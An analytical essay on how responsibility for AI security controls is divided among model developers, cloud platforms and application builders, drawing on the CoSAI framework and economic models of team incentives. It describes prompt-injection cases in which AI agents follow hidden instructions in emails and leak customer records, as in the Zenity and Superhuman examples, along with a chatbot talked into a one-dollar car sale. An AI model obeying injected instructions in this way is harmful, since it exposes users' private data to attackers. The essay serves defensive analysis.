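# Does assigning each AI safety control to a single layer lower total safety effort?

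## Who can stop a jailbreak or a prompt injection

Several companies usually help provide an AI product such as a chatbot or an email assistant. One trains the model, the program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Another runs the platform, hosting the model and selling access to it. A third builds the application that people use and connects the model to its own data and software. The model, platform and application are the product's layers. Sometimes one company covers all three, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but many businesses buy the model and the hosting and build only the application.

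A company can add protective measures, called controls, at each layer. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, scanning incoming messages with a filter, and letting a program send email only to approved addresses. Many controls are meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do what its rules forbid. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against its user's interest.

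More than one company can act against a jailbreak or a prompt injection, so the companies have to settle which of them is responsible for what. Some industry groups now recommend making exactly one party responsible for each control, as the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) does in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). A possible drawback is that the other companies then do less.

### An email with hidden instructions

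In a hypothetical case, an online retailer uses an AI agent, a system that can operate software tools as well as write text, to answer customers' email. The retailer built the agent on a platform it rents from a cloud company, and the platform runs a model that a separate developer trained. The agent can look up orders, addresses and past complaints, and it can send replies. One day it receives what looks like a complaint about a late parcel. The message also contains instructions, hidden further down in white text on a white background, to collect other customers' records and email them to the sender. The agent does so, and nobody at the retailer notices.

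Researchers at the security company Zenity have produced almost exactly this result in a test. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes their attack on a replica of McKinsey's customer-service agent, which the consulting firm had built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a platform for making agents. The researchers connected the replica to a customer database and emailed it instructions. The agent emailed dozens of customer records back to them without anyone having to click on anything.

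### What each layer could have done

The model developer could have trained the model to ignore commands inside an email. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reports in its June 2026 brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that this training includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its developers want. Some developers also train the model to rank sources, so that it prioritises the retailer's instructions over anything a stranger writes.

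The way language models work limits what training can do. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently, and a properly written query keeps whatever the visitor typed on the data side. A language model receives the retailer's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text, without that division, and predicts what comes next. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but David C argued that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

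The cloud company could have put a filter between the inbox and the model. Such filters are often classifiers trained on known attacks, and they can check the incoming text, the outgoing text or the model's internal activity. The company could also have watched for odd behaviour, such as a run of failed tool calls. David C pointed out that an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, so these failures can give early warning. It could also have run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that blocks traffic to unknown destinations. Isolating the platform's customers from one another would not have helped, because the retailer's agent leaked the retailer's own records.

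The retailer had the most options. It could have let the agent open only the records of the customer who wrote in, or send replies only to the address on that customer's account. These limits hold even when the model follows the hidden text, because ordinary software enforces them from outside the model. David C passed on a rule for setting them: an agent processing a person's message should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger cannot browse the retailer's customer files, so an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to either.

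The Frontier Model Forum gave similar advice. It identified three capabilities that are dangerous in combination, which some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The email attack fails if any one of them is missing. One of the Forum's suggestions is to let an email agent process mail only from trusted senders, but a retailer's customer-service agent has to accept mail from strangers. The retailer would have to restrict the agent's access to data or its outgoing mail instead, and each restriction makes the agent somewhat less useful. A more elaborate option is CaMeL, which turns the user's command into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text from an email cannot be treated as a command.

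The retailer could also have had an employee approve every outgoing message, which works if the employee reads each one. The Forum warned that people may ignore approval requests or click through them, leaving the company with only the illusion of oversight.

These assignments are rough because the boundary between platform and application differs between products. The Forum lists sandboxing among the tools of the deployer, the company that offers the agent to users, while CoSAI makes the platform provider accountable for isolating one customer's processes from another's. A retailer that rents bare computing power and runs an open model on it must do much of the platform's work itself.

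### When the user is the attacker

A jailbreak calls for a different mix of controls than a prompt injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorted attacks by who carries them out. In a jailbreak, the primary user of a system tries to get around restrictions on what the model may produce. In what NIST calls indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the attack often harms the primary user.

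People use the term "prompt injection" loosely. NIST also has a category of "direct" prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker, and the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The narrower sense, in which the attacker is a third party, is more useful for working out who should act, because which controls work depends on who the attacker is.

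Suppose the retailer's agent also has a chat window on the website, and a visitor uses it to coax out instructions for writing malicious software. Limits on customer data don't prevent this, because the harm is in the text of the answer. Asking the user to confirm the action doesn't help either, because the user wants it to go ahead. The remaining defenses are mostly the model's training to refuse and the filters around the model. A company that can tell users apart can also log what they do and ban the ones who attack, a measure that NIST recommended along with identity checks. After a prompt injection, though, banning the account holder would punish the victim, and the attacker may not have an account.

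The application's own limits still help against some attacks by users. NIST's examples include users who extract private information from the system or manipulate an agent into running commands on a company's database. A retailer can prevent much of that by restricting what the agent can access.

The retailer also has less reason to prevent jailbreaks than prompt injections. When a prompt injection exposes customer records, the retailer faces angry customers and perhaps a regulator. When a visitor uses its chat window to get malicious software, the retailer may suffer some embarrassment, but the victims are probably people who have never dealt with it. The retailer is therefore likely to spend less on preventing jailbreaks unless someone requires it to.

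### Four meanings of responsibility

After the leak, the retailer's customers will want to know who was responsible. That could mean the company that did the work, the one that must answer for it, the one that pays for the harm or the one that could have prevented it, and these may be different companies.

The cloud company's engineers and the retailer's staff share the work of running the email filter. The engineers maintain it, and the staff switch it on and choose how strict it should be. Accountability for a control is the duty to make sure it exists and works, and to explain what went wrong when it fails. A company can be accountable for work it has handed to somebody else. CoSAI's tables separate responsibility from accountability, so one party may be "responsible" for a task and another "accountable" for it. Other documents combine the two. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation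 Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), for example, makes the company that builds an application both responsible and accountable for controls in its own products.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. A framework can name an accountable party without settling who is liable, and CoSAI expressly leaves liability to law and contracts. Its document also mentions the case of an airline whose chatbot misstated the bereavement fare policy. The airline refused to honour what the chatbot had promised, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay the customer $812.02. A customer in that position does not need to find out who trained the model. The airline might try to recover the money from a supplier, but that would depend on its contracts.

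A contract cannot give a company the technical ability to prevent a harm. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a prompt injection against Superhuman, an email product with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a hostile message in the inbox caused the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form. The root cause was a setting that let the product load images from a Google web address, which also hosts forms that store any data included in a request. Superhuman fixed the problem in its own product. A model developer could have made the assistant less likely to follow the hostile message, but it could not have changed that setting, even if a contract had made it responsible for the leak.

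### Who benefits from protection, and who pays

A public good, such as street lighting, is something one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. Protection against jailbreaks and prompt injections is partly a public good. If a developer trains its model to resist commands in emails, every application built on that model becomes somewhat safer, including those whose makers did nothing. The test on the Copilot Studio replica had a similar outcome. Zenity reported the weakness to Microsoft in February 2025, Microsoft issued a fix in April, and the original attack emails stopped working. Sharbat inferred from further testing that the fix was mainly a filter. If so, it presumably covered agents that other companies had built on the same platform. Microsoft paid for the fix and gave Zenity an $8,000 reward.

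The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security and intelligence agency, has warned that compromised behaviour in one component of an agent system can carry over into later steps and affect the whole system. A company that secures its own component therefore also protects the owners of the other components.

Protection is only partly a public good because companies can keep some of its benefits. A platform can charge extra for its filter. A limit that a retailer places on its own agent mainly protects that retailer's customers. The model developer also gains a little from that limit because it avoids some bad publicity.

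Where the benefits do spread, a company may free ride, doing less because it benefits from what others do. The retailer's engineers might read that the platform filters incoming mail and decide not to restrict where replies can go. The model developer might assume that sensible retailers restrict their agents, and spend its money on something else. Both save, but much of the added risk falls on the retailer's customers, who had no part in either decision. Sharbat cautioned against relying on the platform in this way. Attackers can reword a message that a filter blocks, and the fix had not made Copilot Studio agents safe.

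### Money spent and protection reached

A company can reduce its safety effort without making its product less safe. This depends largely on whether "effort" means the money the company spends or the level of protection it reaches.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 malicious emails reach the retailer in a year. The cloud company spends $100,000 on a filter that stops 90 of them. The retailer spends another $100,000 on its own filter, which its engineers trained on the same known attacks, and it stops the same 90. The retailer also spends $5,000 on a rule that replies can go only to the address on the customer's account, which makes the remaining ten emails harmless. If the retailer drops its filter, total spending falls by almost half, from $205,000 to $105,000, and no more records leak. If it drops the address rule instead, total spending falls by about 2 percent and ten attacks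 succeed.

A low count of prompt injection incidents is a poor guide to how much companies spend on preventing them, and a worse one to what would happen if they spent less. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported on a ranking by OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that lists the main security risks in software. Practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row, although on recorded incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. According to OWASP, experienced teams "already spend real money holding off" the attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, though companies also have reasons to keep quiet about leaks.

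Suppose the three companies in the example divide up the controls, so that only the model developer answers for training, only the cloud company for the filter, and only the retailer for the limits on its agent. Each company knows which job is its own and may do it better as a result. But it also knows which jobs belong to the others, so it may drop measures it used to take as a precaution, or put less into its own control because it expects the others to hold. Does dividing accountability this way lower the companies' total effort? If it does, are the retailer's customers less protected, or do the companies only spend less money?

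## The case for one accountable owner per control

Exclusive accountability is the rule that exactly one party answers for each control. The main reason to expect it to make the retailer's customers safer is that a company that answers alone for a control cannot assume somebody else is looking after it. CoSAI's governing board approved a detailed version of the rule on 26 May 2026, in a framework to which Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM contributed. The framework's principle is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity to prevent overlaps".

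### Blame after an incident

After the leak, the model developer could say that the retailer gave its agent too much access to customer records. The cloud company could blame the retailer's settings, and the retailer's engineers could reply that the model should never have obeyed a stranger's email. All three would be partly right, so the argument could continue while the agent remained vulnerable. In announcing the framework, CoSAI (2026) described this cycle of blame and said it wanted to prevent it. According to CoSAI, responses often stall because nobody has clear authority to detect, contain and repair a failure that involves several companies.

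A missing owner can also cause an incident. Customers manipulated a car dealership's website chatbot into agreeing to sell a new Chevy Tahoe for one dollar. CoSAI says this happened because nobody had decided who should set limits on what the chatbot could agree to, or who should check that the limits were in place. A table listing one owner per control would have exposed the gap. CoSAI argues from examples like this one and gives no figures on how much faster companies with named owners repair their systems.

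The argument about effort is stronger. Suppose the cloud company and the retailer both answer for the email filter, and attackers start wording malicious emails in a new way. Each company may assume that the other will update the filter, so it may go unchanged for weeks. If only the cloud company answers for it, its engineers know that no one else will update it. Some experiments have found that people check an item less carefully when somebody else checks it too. If companies behave the same way, overlapping accountability lowers effort, rather than single ownership.

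Having a single owner can also save money without making anyone less safe, as when the retailer drops a filter that only duplicates the cloud company's. The retailer may keep the savings or spend them on something only it can do, such as restricting what its agent may read and send.

### The model from cloud computing

The rule comes from cloud computing. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, divides security between Amazon and its customers. Amazon handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware and software that run its services. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, such as its own data and settings. The customer's share depends on the service. A company that rents a virtual machine has to update the machine's operating system, while a company that uses Amazon's storage service leaves the operating system to Amazon and manages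 its data and access permissions.

Despite its name, AWS's shared responsibility model rarely makes Amazon and the customer answer for the same thing. AWS lists some controls as shared, but each company carries them out on its own side. For example, Amazon patches its infrastructure and trains its employees, while the customer patches its own operating system and applications and trains its own employees.

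Cloud companies present the customer's lighter workload as an advantage. AWS says its model relieves customers of some of the burden of running controls. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* describes a company that runs everything in its own data centre and hands some responsibilities to Microsoft as it moves to the cloud. A customer that stops guarding its server room after such a move does less work, as both companies intended, and is no less safe if the provider properly guards the server room that replaces it.

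Microsoft also has a version for AI, with layers for the platform, the application and the way people use it. CoSAI extended such three-layer models to five by adding layers for information and for the model provider. Microsoft generally holds that whoever performs a task is responsible for its security, but it wants safety systems at two layers. The platform's system filters harmful inputs, including jailbreaks. The application's system inspects what goes into the prompt and what passes between the application and its plugins and data sources.

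Dividing responsibility this way works better for patching than for prompt injection. Amazon and its customer patch different software, so neither duplicates the other's work, and an investigator can usually tell whose software had the flaw. When a prompt injection arrives in a malicious email, all three companies have a chance to stop the same attack.

### One owner per control, several per risk

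CoSAI works through an incident much like the retailer's, in which a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. Four parties answer for different parts of it:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping customers' processes apart, which limit how far the damage spreads.
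- The application developer answers for checking inputs, for the application's guardrails and for limits on access to data.
- The organisation that deploys the chatbot answers for classifying its data, deciding which data the chatbot may reach and having a plan for incidents.

The retailer built its agent and also deployed it, so it would have the last two roles.

The leak therefore has several owners, even though each control has only one. A company can follow the rule of exclusive accountability and still have several lines of defence, because the rule doesn't limit how many controls it adds. CoSAI includes a sample exercise in which users name a primary owner and "shared risk owners" for each risk, including prompt injection.

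The framework's tables assign different parties to the controls that matter most in the retailer's case. The accountable party answers for the control, and the responsible party does the work.

| Control in CoSAI's tables | Accountable | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety and security systems | Model provider | None named |
| Content filtering and moderation | Model provider | End user or organisation |
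| Application safety systems | Application developer | End user or organisation |
| Integration security | Application developer | End user or organisation |
| Identity and access management | End user or organisation | Platform provider |
| Computing infrastructure | Platform provider | None named |

The cloud company's email filter is hard to classify here. If it counts as content filtering, the model developer answers for it, although the cloud company built and runs it. If it counts as an application safety system, the retailer does. Elsewhere, CoSAI lists "basic guardrails" among the duties of a company that provides a managed AI platform, which suggests that the cloud company is responsible. An owner that cannot change a control is poorly placed to answer for it. Experts cited in TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) similarly argued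 that the authority of companies' chief information security officers must match their accountability.

A company can resolve some of these cases by splitting activities into smaller ones. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026), a security consultant's blog post, considers applications that run on one company's servers and call a model on another's, so that two companies occupy the platform layer. The post keeps to the rule by treating the uptime of the application's servers and the availability of the model as separate activities.

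How broadly each activity is defined also affects how much the companies do. If filtering incoming email is one activity, either the cloud company or the retailer owns it, and the other has a reason to switch its filter off. If the platform's filter and the application's filter are two activities, as in Microsoft's version, each has an owner and both stay on. CoSAI's principle allows either definition, so two companies could follow it and end up with different amounts of protection.

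### Where CoSAI departs from its own rule

CoSAI grades AI agents by how independently they act, from level 0, where the system only provides information, to level 5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. At levels 4 and 5, the agent platform provider and the application developer share accountability for the agent's behaviour. The retailer's agent answers mail without an employee approving each reply, so it probably belongs at level 4. If so, the cloud company and the retailer would share accountability for what the agent did with the hidden instructions.

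The framework also makes parties share responsibility elsewhere. Its table of evidence that companies should collect names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. For the application layer, these are the application developer and the provider of the agent platform. Another table covers documents that a system retrieves and passes to the model, which can carry hidden instructions. When a customer builds on a managed platform, the table marks these documents "Shared".

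A defender of the rule could explain most of these pairings by noting that a layer contains many controls, so two companies can be accountable for the same layer without being accountable for the same control. In its table of cloud services, CoSAI also defines "shared" to mean that each party has its own complementary duties. This explanation works less well for highly autonomous agents, because there the two companies are accountable for the same behaviour. CoSAI seems to have found exclusive accountability hardest to maintain for the systems that can do the most damage unnoticed.

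CoSAI leaves liability to law and contracts, so it sets no consequences for an owner that fails. A model developer listed as a control's owner loses nothing when that control fails unless a contract, a court or a regulator makes it pay.

### Why joint responsibility costs more

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) proved in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that, under certain assumptions, an employer should never make two workers jointly responsible for the same task. They believed this was the first formal derivation, in research on incentives, of the principle of "unity of responsibility" that underlies hierarchies.

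In their model, an employer has many small tasks and two identical workers. The employer cannot see how much attention each worker gives to each task, but every task has its own performance measure, which depends on the total attention the task receives and on luck. The employer pays each worker a fixed sum plus a commission on some or all of the measures. A worker is responsible for a task if the worker's commission on it is above zero, and the two workers are jointly responsible if both their commissions on it are above zero.

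Commissions motivate people, but they also make pay depend on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers demand compensation for this risk. The compensation for one commission is ½ × r × a² × v, where r is the worker's aversion to risk, a is the commission rate and v is the variance of the luck in the measure. Because luck in one measure is unrelated to luck in another, the total compensation for risk is the sum over all the commissions.

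A worker adds attention to a task until the pay from a little more would only equal the added burden. In symbols, a × m = c, where a is the pay per unit of the measure, m is the effect of a little more attention on the measure, and c is the burden that attention adds. c depends only on how hard the worker is already working across all tasks.

Suppose the retailer hires two identical security firms, A and B, to look after an email filter and the limits on outgoing mail. It wants 100 days of work on each control. At first, each firm spends 50 days on the filter and 50 on the limits. The retailer cannot count the days, so it tests both controls every quarter and pays each firm a bonus on each score. The scores depend partly on which attacks happen to be in the test. If each firm wants an extra $3,000 per bonus for taking on that risk, the retailer pays an extra $12,000 across the four bonuses.

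Now the retailer gives the filter to A and the limits to B. Each firm still works 100 days and each control still gets 100 days, so the controls are as good as before. The bonus rates can stay the same because c and m haven't changed. The firms work just as hard, and an extra day on the filter still improves its score by the same amount. Only two bonuses remain, so the retailer pays $6,000 for risk instead of $12,000.

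The retailer could not have made the same saving by halving all four bonuses. Each firm compares its own bonus with its own cost of another day's work, so it would have stopped sooner for half the bonus. When two firms share a job, the employer has to give each the full incentive and pay each for the full risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general case the same way. They divide all the tasks that the two workers share into two groups, so that the first group needs exactly as much attention as worker 1 was giving to the shared tasks in total. Worker 1 gets that group and worker 2 gets the rest. Every task receives the same attention as before and both workers are as busy as before, so the old commission rates still produce the right effort. Some commissions fall to zero, which lowers the cost of risk. An employer can therefore improve on any arrangement in which workers share tasks (Proposition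 5).

The proof holds total effort fixed. The two firms work 200 days both before and after the change, and only the retailer's bill goes down. The retailer might spend the $6,000 on more protection, but the proposition does not cover that. Free riding is not involved either, because the employer always pays enough to get the effort it wants. Proposition 5 is therefore an argument that sole responsibility is cheaper, and it does not establish whether companies put in more or less effort when they adopt sole responsibility.

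The change in the example is also perfectly coordinated, because the retailer reassigns the whole job and B adds the 50 days of work on the limits that A drops. If the retailer only told A that it was no longer responsible for the limits, and B carried on with 50 days, the limits would get half the work they had before.

### How far the proof applies to AI companies

In the example, the retailer hires both firms and sets all their bonuses, but no company in an AI supply chain is in that position. The developer sells the same model to many businesses, and a retailer that gets the model through a cloud platform may have no contract with the developer. Chuvala noted that a company using Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service has to look to the cloud company, not Anthropic, for its incident-response obligations. Because no company controls all the incentives, none can make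 sure that one company takes on the work another gives up.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also count only the gains and costs of the employer and the workers. The retailer's customers, whose records are at stake, matter in the calculation only so far as the retailer cares about losing them, and outsiders harmed by a jailbreak are left out entirely. An employer in the model could therefore find the cheapest way to buy protection and still buy far too little for people outside the contract.

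The two workers are identical so that differences in skill cannot influence the result. The real companies are very different, because only the developer can retrain its model and only the retailer knows which records its agent needs. These differences are a reason to assign each control to the company that can provide it most cheaply, which lawyers and economists call the least-cost avoider, and so they support having a single owner.

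A more damaging assumption is that one worker's time on a task is a perfect substitute for the other's, so a second worker adds only hours. This is about right for the two email filters trained on the same attacks. It is wrong if the second company would have noticed things the first tends to miss, because then the same number of hours gives less protection when they all come from one company.

The proof also assumes that tasks are small and easy to regroup, but training a model to resist hidden instructions is a large job that only its developer can do. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that when tasks are large and vary in size, the need to even out workloads may reverse some of their conclusions. They added that some tasks, such as producing a lot and producing it well, cannot always be given to different people. Whoever sets an email filter's strictness likewise decides both how many attacks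 it stops and how many genuine complaints it blocks.

AI controls are unlikely to fail independently. A new attack technique could get past both the model's training and the cloud company's filter in the same week. This does little to weaken the case for separate owners. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that when two performance measures tend to go wrong together, an employer gains by giving the tasks to different workers, because it can compare their results and allow for shared bad luck.

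The assumption of risk aversion is harder to defend. The saving in Proposition 5 comes entirely from paying fewer people to bear risk, and luck in one contract hardly matters to a cloud company with thousands of customers. If r is zero, the four bonuses cost the retailer no more than the two. Elsewhere in the article, Holmstrom and Milgrom considered a similar objection about large independent sales firms and replied that imperfect measurement can be costly even to parties that do not mind risk. Companies may, for instance, spend money on manipulating the measure. Two companies with bonuses on the same filter test might both pay people to manipulate the score. Avoiding that waste would again be a reason to have one owner, though nobody knows how large the waste would be.

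The most important assumption is that every task has its own measure. The retailer most wants to know whether customer records leaked, and that depends on all the controls together. In the earlier example with 100 malicious emails, the cloud company could cut back on the filter so that it stops 60 instead of 90. The address rule would then make 40 harmless instead of 10, and there would still be no leaks. The retailer could not detect the cutback by counting leaks.

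If the retailer can measure only leaks, the saving from separate responsibility disappears. Firms A and B can still take one job each, but the retailer has to tie both firms' bonuses to leaks. Chance variation in leaks then affects both firms' pay, just as it would if they shared both jobs.

The blame cycle has the same cause, since the companies would have little to argue about if it were obvious which control had failed. CoSAI wants them to ask which layer's controls failed, but a leak like the retailer's can involve a failure at every layer. The model followed the hidden text, the filter let it through and the application allowed the reply. Anthropic, which contributed to the framework, has written that an agent's behaviour depends on four layers working together. It says an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness (the software around the model),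 a tool with too many permissions or an exposed environment. Naming an owner for each control does not determine how much each failure contributed to a leak.

Companies can, however, test controls separately. The retailer can check its settings to see whether the address rule is on. The cloud company can run stored attacks through its filter, and the developer can measure how often the model obeys hidden instructions when no filter protects it. CoSAI asks for such evidence, including attack tests from the model provider, guardrail settings from the platform and safety tests from the application developer. The case for one owner per control depends heavily on these requirements, because without them owners would have little evidence to show that their controls work.

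Separate tests also distort effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss how teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A cloud company that earns a bonus for catching a stored collection of attacks has a similar reason to tune its filter to that collection and neglect attacks nobody has seen yet. Their remedy is to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. In their model, the second worker should then get weaker incentives and do less work. Among the retailer's suppliers, that worker could well be the model developer, since resistance to unknown attacks is much harder to measure than an address rule.

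The remedy is not available for the filter, because the same engineers work on the same software to catch both old and new attacks. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured part of a job is essential and the worker cannot hand it to anyone else, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus. They assumed that people will do some work without a bonus. A cloud company on such a contract might run a good filter out of professional pride or concern for its reputation, but it would not be responsible for the filter under the definition in Proposition 5.

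## The case for making several layers answer for the same failure

A company that answers only for its own control has little reason to worry about gaps between controls. Overlapping accountability, which makes two or more companies answer for the same control or harm, gives it a reason. If the model developer, the cloud company and the retailer all have to pay when customer records leak, each gains from any measure that prevents a leak, even one that isn't assigned to it. How much each gains depends on how they divide the cost.

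### Why splitting a loss weakens incentives

Suppose a leak costs the retailer's customers $9 million, and the three companies compensate them in equal shares. The cloud company could prevent the leak with a better filter for $5 million. The filter costs less than the harm it prevents, but it would save the cloud company only $3 million, so the cloud company doesn't buy it. The developer and the retailer likewise reject any safeguard against the leak that would cost them more than $3 million.

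Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, traced this kind of free riding to a general feature of teams whose members divide their whole joint result among themselves. In the proof, which Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out in full, nobody can see how hard anyone else works. Each member i chooses an effort aᵢ at a cost vᵢ, and the efforts together produce an output x. For the three companies, the output is the loss they avoid. The team does best if each member adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it adds to output:

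∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′

A member who receives only a share sᵢ of any extra output stops sooner, when

sᵢ × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′

The two conditions agree only if sᵢ is 1 for every member. But the three members' shares of an extra dollar add up to 1, so they cannot all be 1.

A team might try a sudden penalty, such as docking everyone's pay when output falls just short of a target. Border explains why this also fails if the team always hands out its whole output. Nobody can tell who slacked, so the penalty has to hit everyone and be large enough to deter each member. If slacking saves a member about $1 and costs the team $1, deterring everyone in a team of three takes about $3 in penalties. Output has fallen by only $1, so the team would have to throw away the other $2 instead of handing it out.

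Making one company pay for the whole leak does not solve the problem either. The cloud company would face the full $9 million, but the developer and the retailer would face nothing. Under both rules the three companies together stand to lose $9 million. For the right incentives, each would have to stand to lose $9 million, or $27 million in total. CoSAI's rule avoids this problem only where somebody can test each control separately.

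### Making every company face the whole loss

Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outside party, so that the payments no longer have to add up to the loss. After a leak, each of the three companies would pay $9 million. The customers would receive $9 million, and the outsider, perhaps a public fund, would keep the other $18 million.

The fund could offset this burden by returning the money to the companies. If the chance of a leak is one in ten each year, the fund collects $1.8 million a year on average, so it could pay each company $600,000 every year, whether or not a leak occurs. On average the companies would then pay no more than if they had split each loss three ways. Each would still lose $9 million more in a year with a leak than in a year without one, so the cloud company would buy the $5 million filter.

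Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, noted that the outsider gains when the team fails. The managers of a fund that receives $18 million per leak would have a reason to welcome leaks. Without an outsider, the members would have to destroy money after a bad result, and they would all prefer to tear up the contract and share the money. Members may also stop taking care if they expect others to fail. A retailer that expects the cloud company to fall short, and so expects to pay anyway, may not bother with its own precautions.

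Rasmusen found that a team can sometimes do without the outsider if its members dislike risk. After a bad result, the contract either imposes a heavy loss on one member chosen at random and gives the proceeds to the others, or punishes everyone except one member chosen at random. Fear of the lottery keeps everyone working, but only if they are risk-averse enough or have enough to lose. One such lottery is unlikely to worry a large cloud company.

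The state could also act as the outsider. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) discuss legal scholar Steven Shavell's proposal to make the parties in automated-vehicle accidents pay damages to the state. They object that victims who receive nothing have no reason to sue. A fund that compensates the customers first would avoid that objection, but companies would still need persuading to pay for the same leak three times.

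### Separate jobs, shared results

Two companies can share accountability without doing the same work. *Teams versus individual accountability* (Corts, 2007) compares arrangements in which exactly one person does each task and only the accountability for results differs. Its example is a sales force, but the comparison also applies to the retailer.

Suppose the retailer has two AI agents, one for email and one for the chat window on its website. Each needs a filter and limits on what it may do. The retailer hires security firms A and B again. It can measure each agent's security record, but it cannot tell how much of the record is due to the filter and how much to the limits.

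Under what Corts calls individual accountability, firm A looks after the filter and sets the limits for the email agent, and firm B does the same for the chat agent. Each firm's pay depends on its own agent's record. In a team, A looks after both filters, B sets the limits for both agents, and each firm's pay depends on both agents' records.

Individual accountability is a problem because a single bonus has to motivate two jobs. Corts uses γ (gamma) for how many times as strongly the record responds to one job as to an equally valuable one. Suppose the record counts incidents, and the limits mostly make incidents less serious. Work on the filter might then improve the record twice as much as equally useful work on the limits, so γ is 2. A firm with one bonus for the whole record then does twice as much work on the filter as on the limits.

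In the model, each unit of work on any job is worth 1 to the retailer, and e units cost the firm e²/2, so the best amount is one unit on each of the four jobs. If the firms don't mind risk, the best bonus under individual accountability is 0.6 per point on the record, and each firm does 1.2 units of work on its filter and 0.6 on its limits. If the firms are held accountable as a team, the retailer can pay A 0.5 per point and B 1 per point, and every job gets exactly one unit.

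The team raises the value of the work, minus its cost, from 1.8 to 2.0. For firms that don't mind risk, the gain is (γ − 1)²/(1 + γ²), which is 0.2 when γ is 2 and zero when γ is 1. Total work also rises, from 3.6 units to 4. In this case, making each firm solely accountable for one agent lowers total effort and misdirects some of the rest.

But team accountability also makes each firm's pay depend on luck in both records. When γ is 1, the team has no advantage to offset this added risk, so individual accountability is better if the firms are at all risk-averse. When γ is 2 and the two records are equally noisy, individual accountability is better under Corts's formulas once risk aversion multiplied by the variance of the luck exceeds about 0.30. When γ is 4, that threshold is about 1.26. A large cloud company is probably well below both thresholds, but a two-person security firm may not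 be.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed a separate measure for every task and wrote that the tasks could always be redefined to fit this assumption. Corts replied that this works only if the measures are numerous and different enough to tell the tasks apart. He also disagreed with their advice to separate easily measured tasks from hard-to-measure ones. If nobody works without a bonus, and the email record is precise but the chat record mostly reflects luck, it can be better to give each firm one of the email jobs.

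If the separate tests that CoSAI's rule relies on are poor and the incident record is better, Corts's result is a reason to keep firm A working on the filters and firm B on the limits, but make both answer for incidents.

The model's other assumptions, however, are favorable to shared accountability. The retailer sets all the bonuses and keeps whatever the firms don't receive, so it acts as Holmstrom's outsider. Each job also adds its own value regardless of what happens to the others, so neither firm can rely on the other's work. In the email attack, by contrast, the retailer's address rule makes the filter less necessary, which encourages free riding.

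Some businesses choose shared accountability. Corts cites research by Dunlop and Weil on American clothing manufacturers, in which 80 percent of the firms with team-based production used group incentives. Among firms with traditional assembly lines, none did, and 98 percent paid individual piece rates. But members of a sewing team can watch one another work, while a retailer cannot watch a developer train its model.

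### What the law already makes companies share

Suppose a customer lost $900 because of the leak. Under joint and several liability, the customer could collect all $900 from any one of the responsible parties, such as the retailer. The retailer could then demand the cloud company's and the developer's shares from them, which lawyers call contribution. Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, contrast this rule with several liability, under which a victim can collect from each party only that party's share.

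Once the companies have settled with each other, each has paid what it would have paid under several liability, so joint and several liability does not make every company face the whole loss. If all three can pay and they share losses equally, each still acts as if a $9 million leak cost $3 million.

When one of the companies is bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts, the others have to cover its share. A retailer that may have to do this has a reason to choose suppliers that are careful and able to pay, and to check on them. A table that gives each control a separate owner does not provide this incentive to look after other layers.

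European data protection law has a rule of this kind for leaks. It distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle the data for them. Under the General Data Protection Regulation's *CHAPTER VIII Remedies, liability and penalties*, each controller or processor responsible for damage from the same processing is liable for all of it. One that pays in full can then claim back the others' shares, and a company that proves it was in no way responsible pays nothing. The retailer would be a controller and the cloud company probably a processor. A developer whose model runs on the cloud company's servers may never handle the data, in which case the rule would not apply to it.

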